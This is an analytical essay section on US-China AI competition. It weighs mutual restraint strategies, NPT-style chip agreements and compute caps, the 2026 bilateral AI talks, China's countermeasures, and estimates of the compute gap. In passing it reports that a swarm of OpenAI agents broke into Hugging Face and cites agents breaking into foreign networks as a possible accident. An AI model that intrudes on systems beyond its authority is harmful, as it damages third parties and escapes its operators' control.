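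## The case for mutual restraint and agreed limits

The United States can decide on its own whether to sell chips to China. Some strategists doubt that either choice can make the competition safe, because China will still decide how fast to build AI and how to react to an American lead. They think stability depends on what both governments do. One group wants each country to refrain from attacking the other's AI industry and to prepare for shocks, which would not require a treaty. Another wants the two governments to negotiate limits on AI and verify that both comply.

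### Restraint without a treaty

Mazarr, who co-wrote RAND's critique of deterrence by sabotage, thinks the strategy's advocates are preparing for the wrong danger, a sudden leap that would give one country power over all the others. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. Many of the benefits would take years to appear, because scientists have to confirm discoveries and factories have to build new products. If so, neither country would face a moment when it had to attack or submit. Mazarr worries more about a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist making a pathogen with AI's help, or an AI system doing serious damage that nobody intended. A swarm of OpenAI's agents caused an emergency of the latter kind when it broke into Hugging Face.

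Mazarr calls the alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would make the promise official doctrine. American intelligence agencies would follow AI progress abroad and learn to trace attacks to their source. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to cripple by dispersing and hardening data centres, building spare capacity, and training people to keep essential services going when systems fail. Mazarr compares this to the nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, which in his view kept the Cold War peace.

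The plan's four elements include neither chip denial nor a treaty. Mazarr wants the two governments to coordinate against proliferation dangers that both fear, particularly terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. A supporter of the plan could accept some chip controls as insurance against falling behind. But controls meant to put China far behind, as in Anthropic's preferred scenario, would work against the plan, which is supposed to assure each side that the other cannot dominate it.

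The plan depends heavily on gradual AI progress, and Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change everything. Amodei's account of recursive self-improvement and Parrack's estimate of how a lead compounds both suggest a much faster shift in power than Mazarr expects. Faster progress would leave less time to build resilience and would make it harder to believe a promise not to attack.

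Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, try not to depend on a forecast. Their AGI Rideout strategy takes its name from nuclear forces that can "ride out" a first strike and still retaliate, and applies the idea to a rival's breakthrough in AI. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. If Chinese AI made American submarines easier to find, for example, the United States would have less reason to panic if it had other means of retaliation ready, and China would have less reason to risk an attack.

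The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down, so chip denial, which slows a rival, has no obvious place in it, though a government could pursue both. The military preparations concern rival states, but stronger infrastructure would also help against terrorists who obtained a capable model.

The economic benefits of resilience may also outweigh its costs. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries compete over the long run on what they gain from AI minus what they lose to accidents, misuse and disruption. In an invented example, two countries start with economies of the same size. One gains 10 per cent a year from AI and loses 4 per cent to accidents, while the more careful one gains 8 per cent and loses 1 per cent. After 20 years of compound growth at 6 and 7 per cent, the careful country's economy would be about a fifth larger. This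 gives a government a selfish reason to take precautions even if its rival takes none.

Preparation cannot guarantee survival, however. A country can withstand a new missile defence or a wave of cyberattacks, but perhaps not a superintelligence that nobody controls, whichever country built it. People who take that danger seriously usually want limits on what both the United States and China build.

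### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for such limits. It came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they can obtain civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Under Article III, members may supply nuclear material and the equipment for processing it to states without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards, which include these inspections.

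The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has lasted, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left. Of its promises, disarmament has fared worst. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Today, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026). AI proposals borrow mainly from Article III of the NPT, which covers inspections and exports of nuclear material, and apply similar rules to chips.

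### A chip agreement on the same lines

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, works out one version, called the Secure Chips Agreement.

| Nuclear regime | Belfield's equivalent |
|---|---|
| The International Atomic Energy Agency sets safeguards and inspects | An International AI Agency sets standards for training frontier models and monitors compliance |
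| Members supply nuclear material and equipment only under safeguards | Members sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that the agency finds compliant |
| Members can obtain civilian nuclear technology | Compliant states can keep buying the chips they need to train and run frontier models |

National laws would come first. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations would notify its government and, in time, submit a risk assessment. It would protect the model's weights, let auditors see how it used its data centres, and pass safety tests before release. The international agency would then check that each government was enforcing these rules.

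The chip agreement would develop in four stages. First, governments would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its sales. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the register. Next, each holder would become responsible for chips that went missing, and inspectors would make random checks. Manufacturers would then add security features to the chips, such as a way to confirm their location. In the last stage, members would begin refusing chips to states that had not joined the agency or did not meet its standards.

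The founding members could be few, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three firms, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the nuclear suppliers control. Members would also keep their leverage after a sale, because chips go out of date. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a state that lost access to new chips would be using chips less than a quarter as fast as the newest ones after three years.

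Some of the plan's assumptions are out of date. Belfield expected a new generation of frontier models every one or two years, which would have limited the monitoring needed, but Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5 in June, just two months later. The plan also assumes that better models will keep needing more compute. If developers learned to match frontier models with far fewer chips, the members' main means of enforcement would weaken.

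### What might bring China in

Belfield expects China to start outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and allied fears of Chinese spying. China could join later by adopting the same rules, opening its data centres to the agency's checks and proving that it complied. It could then buy the best chips. Current American rules offer no such path. A Chinese company can obtain a licence for an H200 by meeting conditions, but it cannot qualify for a Blackwell chip whatever it does.

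Access to chips may be a weaker incentive than it looked in 2024. Beijing has since held up most of the H200s that Washington approved, partly to protect its own chipmakers. China is trying to escape its dependence on foreign chips, and it would still be dependent if five American-aligned governments could cut off its supply again. The nuclear treaty also gave China a better position than Belfield's plan would. China joined the treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, after years of denouncing it as discriminatory. Under Belfield's plan, China would have to apply, and its competitors would help judge the application.

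Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations who supported the chip controls in 2023, wants China to help found a non-proliferation regime for AI. In an interview with The Wire China in May 2026, he said the Cold War powers managed their own rivalry through deterrence and arms limits, and separately used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep bombs from everyone else. He proposed that Washington and Beijing do the same with AI. Under his proposal, each government would review powerful models before release, much as drug regulators review medicines, and would bar developers from publishing their weights. Other countries would have to follow, he argued, because none has a complete AI industry of its own.

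China would have reason to join a deal partly for its own security, since criminals could use a freely available model like Mythos to attack Chinese networks too. Mallaby would also consider loosening or removing the chip controls in exchange for a deal, but not beforehand. He thought the controls had left China only about six months behind, so the United States would lose little by trading them away.

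Mallaby based his view of Chinese opinion on about 30 conversations in eight days. People kept raising AI safety unprompted, which contradicted what former Biden officials had told him. But his Chinese translator warned that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster. Mallaby also reported objections from two colleagues. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, pointed out that a treaty could define a nuclear weapon much more easily than a forbidden use of AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, expected the compute shortage to hurt China more as models grew, which would make the controls too valuable to trade away now.

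### Limits on the leaders themselves

Mallaby's plan would let both powers keep building better models, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that they stop. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in any training run and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while keeping existing AI applications available. Because the members would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used.

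Such a cap would have to fall as training methods improved. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that experts revise it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. If the computation needed falls fourfold a year, the rate Amodei gave for training costs, a cap that starts at T₀ must after *t* years be

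T(t) = T₀ / 4^t

A cap of 10^26 operations would drop to about 6 × 10^24 in two years. A forbidden run would then take about 6,000 H200s for a month instead of about 100,000, and a government or company could hide the smaller number much more easily.

Like the nuclear treaty, these plans close trade to outsiders. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, an article of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, would let members sell chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but not to non-members. Officials would normally approve chip sales between members but would be stricter about equipment, because a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and then leave the treaty with factories that would keep producing for years.

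A joint cap would appeal to China because it would also bind the United States. Another proposal, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, would replace unilateral American controls with compute rules that apply equally to both countries. The country that is behind gains the most from a limit on the leader, as long as the limit does not also keep it behind permanently.

Sceptics see the same fact as a warning. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that specialises in nuclear deterrence, argues that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. The institute says American courts would make companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that its members ignored it. A treaty that relied on each country's own courts would indeed be dangerous for the United States, which is a reason to require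 inspections. China's response to a demand for inspections would reveal a good deal about its intentions.

Refusing inspections would still not prove that a country intended to cheat. Soviet leaders resisted inspections on their territory for decades, and the arms treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets. American AI laboratories also have secrets to protect, so the United States may object to inspections as well as China.

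### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and now at Anthropic, while Beijing sent diplomats and political officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the mismatch between the delegations in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official dialogue on AI then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart it.

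On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Stanciuc noted that the discussion left out chip controls (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue, with another round due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

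Commentators compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Its most obvious use would be to explain an accident, such as a company's AI agents breaking into foreign networks, before the other side mistook it for an attack. The announcement did not define what counts as an incident or oblige anyone to report one. Either side could also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

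Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, but how much further is unclear, because Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and once to major operations. A rule covering any military decision could rule out automatic defences that shoot down missiles faster than a person can react, which a rule limited to major operations might allow. In China's account, published as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic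 stability", a phrase that in Chinese usage covers far more than AI.

None of this limits how much compute either country may use or what models its companies may train. A treaty also looks unlikely while Trump is president. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

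MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest dialogue in which experts exchange ways of testing models and preventing accidents. Each country would adopt what it finds useful, and neither would demand anything in return. As a guide to what to share, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. But these exchanges don't commit a government to anything it would not do alone. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that a leaders' agreement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models and follow up.

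### Whether chip denial helps or prevents an agreement

Some supporters of negotiation think the chip controls hinder it. Mallaby called the controls an act of aggression and said China could hardly see them otherwise. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, criticised Anthropic's May 2026 paper for presenting China's progress as the product of loopholes and theft. He wrote that such a strategy "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", as quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

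The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* takes the opposite view, arguing that Beijing has little willingness to make or keep serious safety commitments and sees the talks as a way to get technology. It therefore recommends that Washington limit the talks to safety and tighten export controls at the same time, in a campaign of "maximum pressure".

Both sides may be describing real effects. Let *A* be what an agreement is worth to China if the United States keeps it, *L* what China loses if the United States breaks it, *q* the chance China gives to American compliance, and *N* China's prospects without a deal. China then has reason to sign if

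qA − (1 − q)L > N

Denying chips lowers *N*, which is the leverage argument, and offering to lift the controls once China signs raises *A*. But if the controls convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep China down permanently, *q* falls. Suppose *A* and *L* are both 10 and *q* is 0.6. A deal is then worth 2 to China, which refuses it if *N* is 3 but signs if tighter controls cut *N* to 1. If those controls also reduce *q* to 0.5, the deal is worth nothing and China still refuses.

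When *q* falls, an agreement's value to China falls by the drop in *q* multiplied by (A + L), so distrust does the most damage to agreements with the most at stake. A hotline can survive deep suspicion because it risks little, but a treaty that capped training and opened data centres to inspectors could survive it only if the inspections gave each side early warning of cheating. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* makes a related point, that economic pressure works only when the target can bear the consequences of conceding. No amount of pressure will make a state give up something it considers essential to its survival, and Chinese leaders may well see advanced AI that way.

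The record so far fits this pattern. The Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Xi neither cancelled the meeting nor refused to discuss AI. Chip controls evidently do not prevent small agreements. There is little sign that the controls produced those agreements, though, since China made no significant concession. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Advocates of a lead can reply that Mythos frightened China because an American company had it first. That supports the value of a lead, but it does not show that chip controls created one.

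Belfield proposes keeping restrictions on a country until it accepts inspections, then lifting them. This is meant to use the restrictions as leverage without destroying trust. China would have to believe that the chips would arrive, which is hard after Washington's reversals in 2025 and would be harder if Congress banned Blackwell sales.

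## How Beijing sees the controls and responds

Chinese officials say the United States uses security as an excuse to hold their country back. Beijing protests against the chip controls, but it also keeps out most of the chips that Washington has agreed to sell.

### The official objection

The US Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and two Chinese ministries condemned it the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for American laws that bind companies outside the United States. The term fits this rule, under which a Malaysian data centre may need American permission to serve a Chinese customer.

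The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and of departing from what Trump and Xi had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, as the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry discussed whether the chips have military uses.

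China took much the same complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, two months after the first controls. The United States replied that the organisation was the wrong place to judge a country's security measures.

Statements by American officials are some of Beijing's best evidence. In September 2022, three weeks before those first controls, Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a foreign essay that opposes the controls, traces the controls to researchers who wanted to limit compute so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. According to the essay, these researchers shifted their focus from misuse in general to China in 2021 and 2022.

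The same essay describes the companies that build China's best models as civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. This is weak reassurance, because an army can adopt a published model without its developer's help, and the military procurement documents that Bresnick describes repeatedly mention DeepSeek's models. The United States therefore has a military reason for some controls. Beijing has a stronger objection to the breadth of the controls, because a rule that covers every company with a Chinese parent affects carmakers and banks as well as suppliers to the army.

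### China's proposals for governing AI

In October 2023, Xi Jinping presented China's alternative, the Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for testing AI systems for risks, UN talks on an international AI institution, and cooperation against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercion that disrupt the AI supply chain, plainly a reference to the chip controls.

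China's later proposals emphasize access to AI more. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

Chinese documents describe much the same danger of misuse as Hendrycks and his co-authors. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, warns that AI could help people without expertise to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. China also presented a network of AI safety organisations at the Paris summit of February 2025, according to The Cairo Review.

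China and the United States disagree over what a supplier may refuse to export on non-proliferation grounds. In December 2021 China won a UN General Assembly resolution, over American opposition, urging states not to let non-proliferation controls obstruct peaceful uses of technology. The argument comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that forgo nuclear weapons keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. Applied to AI, it suggests that a country that keeps dangerous models away from terrorists should be able to buy chips.

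So far these proposals have required little of Beijing. None would cap a Chinese training run or let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre, and an organisation open to every country would probably be slow to restrict anyone. But they put China on record as treating terrorist misuse of AI as a shared problem, and American negotiators could hold it to that position.

### Paying for a domestic chip industry

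China began spending heavily to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted them. Its main state investor in the industry, known as the Big Fund, raised about 343 billion yuan in two rounds, in 2014 and 2019. A third round in May 2024, the first since the American controls, raised another 344 billion yuan (then about $47 billion), about as much as the first two combined.

In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's biggest foundry (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The same month, a group of Chinese chip companies launched a 3.91 billion yuan fund (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). In July the state insurer China Life said it would contribute 4.999 billion yuan to a new 5 billion yuan fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor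 fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). These sums are small beside the Big Fund's, but insurers can wait many years for a return, which suits chipmaking, where factories take a long time to pay for themselves.

A government plan for electronics manufacturing up to 2030, released on 15 September 2026, makes "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" its top priority. Analysts told People's Daily Online that this meant rebuilding the whole industry instead of fixing one weak point at a time (*China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, 2026).

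Beijing also creates customers for these factories. According to Bresnick, it has told data centre operators in China to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools domestically. Liu's *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (2026) cites market sources who described direct pressure on AI companies to use local chips.

By June, China was drafting a far larger scheme, a national network of AI data centres that would cost about $295 billion over five years and use 80 per cent Chinese technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). James (2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*) pointed out that Chinese factories might not make enough chips to meet the plan's 2028 timeline.

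### Rationing American chips

Beijing has treated the H200 as a temporary supplement to Chinese chips. After Washington opened the way for sales early in 2026, Chinese officials at first restricted purchases. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that by July they planned to let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers if each company explained why Chinese chips would not meet its needs. Feng also cites Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, as saying that domestic chips were unlikely to end China's shortage of computing power soon.

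China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, AsiaOne reported, which is less than a quarter of the number BIS had licensed by May. Most of the chips that each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). This limited the mainland's dependence on Nvidia while still giving Chinese companies some use of its chips. It also left those companies more exposed to the November rule, which covers data centres abroad.

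Chinese regulators also have security concerns about American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, and cited proposals in Congress to build location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips in November 2026, which gave Beijing another argument for caution. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026, Global Times) quoted Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who said companies that had planned to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

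### Minerals as a counterweight

China makes no chips that are indispensable to American companies, but it refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for both metals. In December 2024, one day after BIS extended its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned the sale of gallium and germanium to the United States.

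China's rare-earth controls came later. It imposed controls in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, then announced more in October that copied the method of the American chip controls. For the first time, China claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift notes in *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence if those materials made up as little as 0.1 per cent of a product's value, and officials would have reviewed sales for advanced chipmaking case by case.

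Beijing paused the October measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington in turn suspended for a year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. China had therefore used its minerals to win a concession on export controls, which it had failed to do through three years of diplomatic protest.

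| Announced | What China restricted | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | All goods with both civilian and military uses, for American military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including two that high-performance magnets need | In force, with licences case by case |
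| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology, and some battery and graphite materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China extended the gallium suspension on 24 November, eight days after BIS announced the remote-access rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But it lasts only two months, compared with a year for the original suspension. The gallium and rare-earth suspensions both end before mid-February, when data centres already serving Chinese companies must have their American licences. The timing may be partly chance, since Beijing chose the rare-earth date a week before the American rule appeared. It still lets China restore the restrictions while licence applications are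 pending.

Zhou defended China's mineral controls as a way to protect national security and prevent wider instability. American officials defend the chip controls in much the same terms, but Beijing rejects their argument.

### Open models and what executives admit

Chinese policy encourages companies to publish model weights. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for supporting open-source communities. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, argued that open models are safer because more people can find their flaws.

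Open release also helps Chinese chipmakers, because each model adapted to their hardware makes it a little easier for developers to leave Nvidia. DeepSeek has published the weights of its V4-Pro model, and an open-source project has adapted it to run on several configurations of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tao. When the Chinese company SenseTime released a small model on 17 November, more than ten domestic chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day, as Chen reported in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026).

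This policy is hard to reconcile with Beijing's warnings about terrorists, who can download the same weights. The revised safety framework acknowledges that criminals could make open models malicious, but the government has so far treated the benefits of openness as outweighing that risk.

Chinese executives have been franker than their government about chip shortages. In their statements of November 2026, the ministries complained of damage to Chinese companies' rights and to supply chains but did not mention a shortage. At an event in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Lin said serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, while American laboratories could devote huge amounts to research. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said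 at the same event that the gap might be widening.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, kept closer to the official line. He told the People's Daily in June 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips, because Huawei could make up for weaker ones by linking many together. As a domestic supplier, Ren has reason to play down the shortage, while buyers such as Lin and Tang have some reason to stress it if they want permission to import. Beijing's decision to admit some H200s for training suggests that it believes the buyers, at least for now.

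### What would make a narrower American aim credible

Suppose Washington announced that its controls were aimed only at terrorists and rogue states. Chinese officials could test that claim against the rules themselves, and most of the rules would count against it:

- A company needs a licence because its parent is Chinese, even if it can account for every chip. In the five countries that BIS considers risky, companies with an American parent can avoid the requirement.
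- The remote-access rule begins at about 760 H200s. A terrorist group could run a large model on eight, so the threshold affects AI companies and leaves small groups alone.
- H200 sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. That keeps China behind but does nothing to keep a chip from a smuggler.
- The equipment controls stop China from making advanced chips, and no terrorist group is going to build a chip factory.
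- The government takes 25 per cent on each H200, which looks odd if the chip is too dangerous to sell freely.

The November 2026 rule also removed the only American export control on model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, but a government mainly worried about terrorists would have been more likely to replace it.

Some conditions do fit the narrower aim of preventing misuse. For example, buyers of H200s have to screen their own customers, and North Korea and Iran are under embargo too. So preventing misuse is one purpose of the policy, but it may not be the only one, because many of its American supporters openly say that they want a lead over China.

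A statement alone should therefore change little in Beijing, because a government bent on containment would make it just as readily. How far any step should persuade depends on how much likelier it is from a government with the narrow aim:

odds after = odds before × (chance if the aim is narrow ÷ chance if the aim is containment)

Suppose Chinese officials see a 10 per cent chance that the controls have a narrow aim and a 90 per cent chance that they are meant to contain China. A statement that Washington would be equally likely to make in either case would not change that estimate. Now suppose Washington dropped the parent-company test, a step it would have an 80 per cent chance of taking if its aim were narrow but only a 10 per cent chance if its aim were containment. The probability of a narrow aim would rise to about 47 per cent. A second, independent step of the same strength would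 raise it to about 88 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why Beijing would want to see several changes that a government seeking containment would be unlikely to make.

The first would be a licence based on conduct. Any company that accounted for its chips and screened its users could buy the same hardware, wherever its parent was based, and American cloud companies would have to meet the same conditions. The sales cap and the broad equipment controls would end, but military users could remain barred. China's gallium policy now works roughly like this, allowing ordinary American buyers to import the metal but not the Pentagon's suppliers.

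Chip tracking serves the narrow aim best, but after the Nvidia summons, Beijing would probably treat an American tracking system as espionage. Each country might therefore have to keep its own register, with checks that both accept.

Congress would also have to write the changes into law, because Chinese companies have seen agency rules reversed within months. Even then, Beijing would probably keep funding its own chip industry, since a later Congress could restore the old controls.

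## How far the controls hold back Chinese AI

China's disadvantage looks enormous in studies of chip production, moderate in studies of the computing power available to Chinese companies from any source, and small in tests of finished models. These findings are compatible because Chinese companies make up for much of what Chinese factories cannot produce by renting, importing and smuggling American chips. Developers can also build good models with fewer chips by using better methods or learning from other people's models. The controls could therefore be doing great damage to China's chip industry while slowing its AI models by only a few months.

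### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so Epoch converts both totals into an equivalent number of H100s, an older Nvidia chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H200. Huawei would make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range.

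In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire made a similar comparison using Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. In the median case, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, providing less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. In an aggressive case with double the number of Huawei chips, the company's computing power would still fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

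McGuire's aggressive figure for Huawei's 2025 output, 800,000 chips, was twice the highest public estimate at the time, but Epoch now thinks Huawei made about that many. Analysts had badly underestimated Huawei, but correcting the error raises its output relative to Nvidia's by only a few percentage points. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence because both use figures from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Epoch's separate database of chip sales also takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts. Huawei's output would be near a fifth of Nvidia's only if all of these sources were wrong by a factor of five or more.

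Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, to produce 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. But Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind of memory, and about a third use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the controls of December 2024 or smuggled in afterwards.

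Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Its share would be about 3 per cent measured by memory bandwidth, which is often a better measure than arithmetic for running a finished model. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

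Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sought to make up for weak chips by linking many of them together. Epoch considers this the area where Huawei competes best, since Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But data slows down as it crosses such a large system, and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

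The evidence that the controls work is strongest in chipmaking, because engineers can trace each weakness in Chinese chips to something China cannot buy. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei hopes to make up for the lower density by stacking layers of circuits, but it does not plan to do so in its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028.

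### Computing power from every source

The compute gap between the United States and China differs from the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Chinese developers use large numbers of American chips.

Rhodium Group, a research firm with a large China practice, published *Recursive Self-Denial* on 2 December 2026. The paper compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. This differs a little from comparing the two countries' developers, because American companies also have data centres abroad and rent some of their domestic capacity to foreigners. The paper works out two scenarios.

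In the transactional scenario, President Trump strikes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium assumes that the government closes existing loopholes in both scenarios, since requiring Chinese companies to rent through approved providers would have little effect if they could get the chips elsewhere. The figures below show how many times more compute the United States has than China.

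| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China expands chip output slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12, up from 6 | 17 | 5 |

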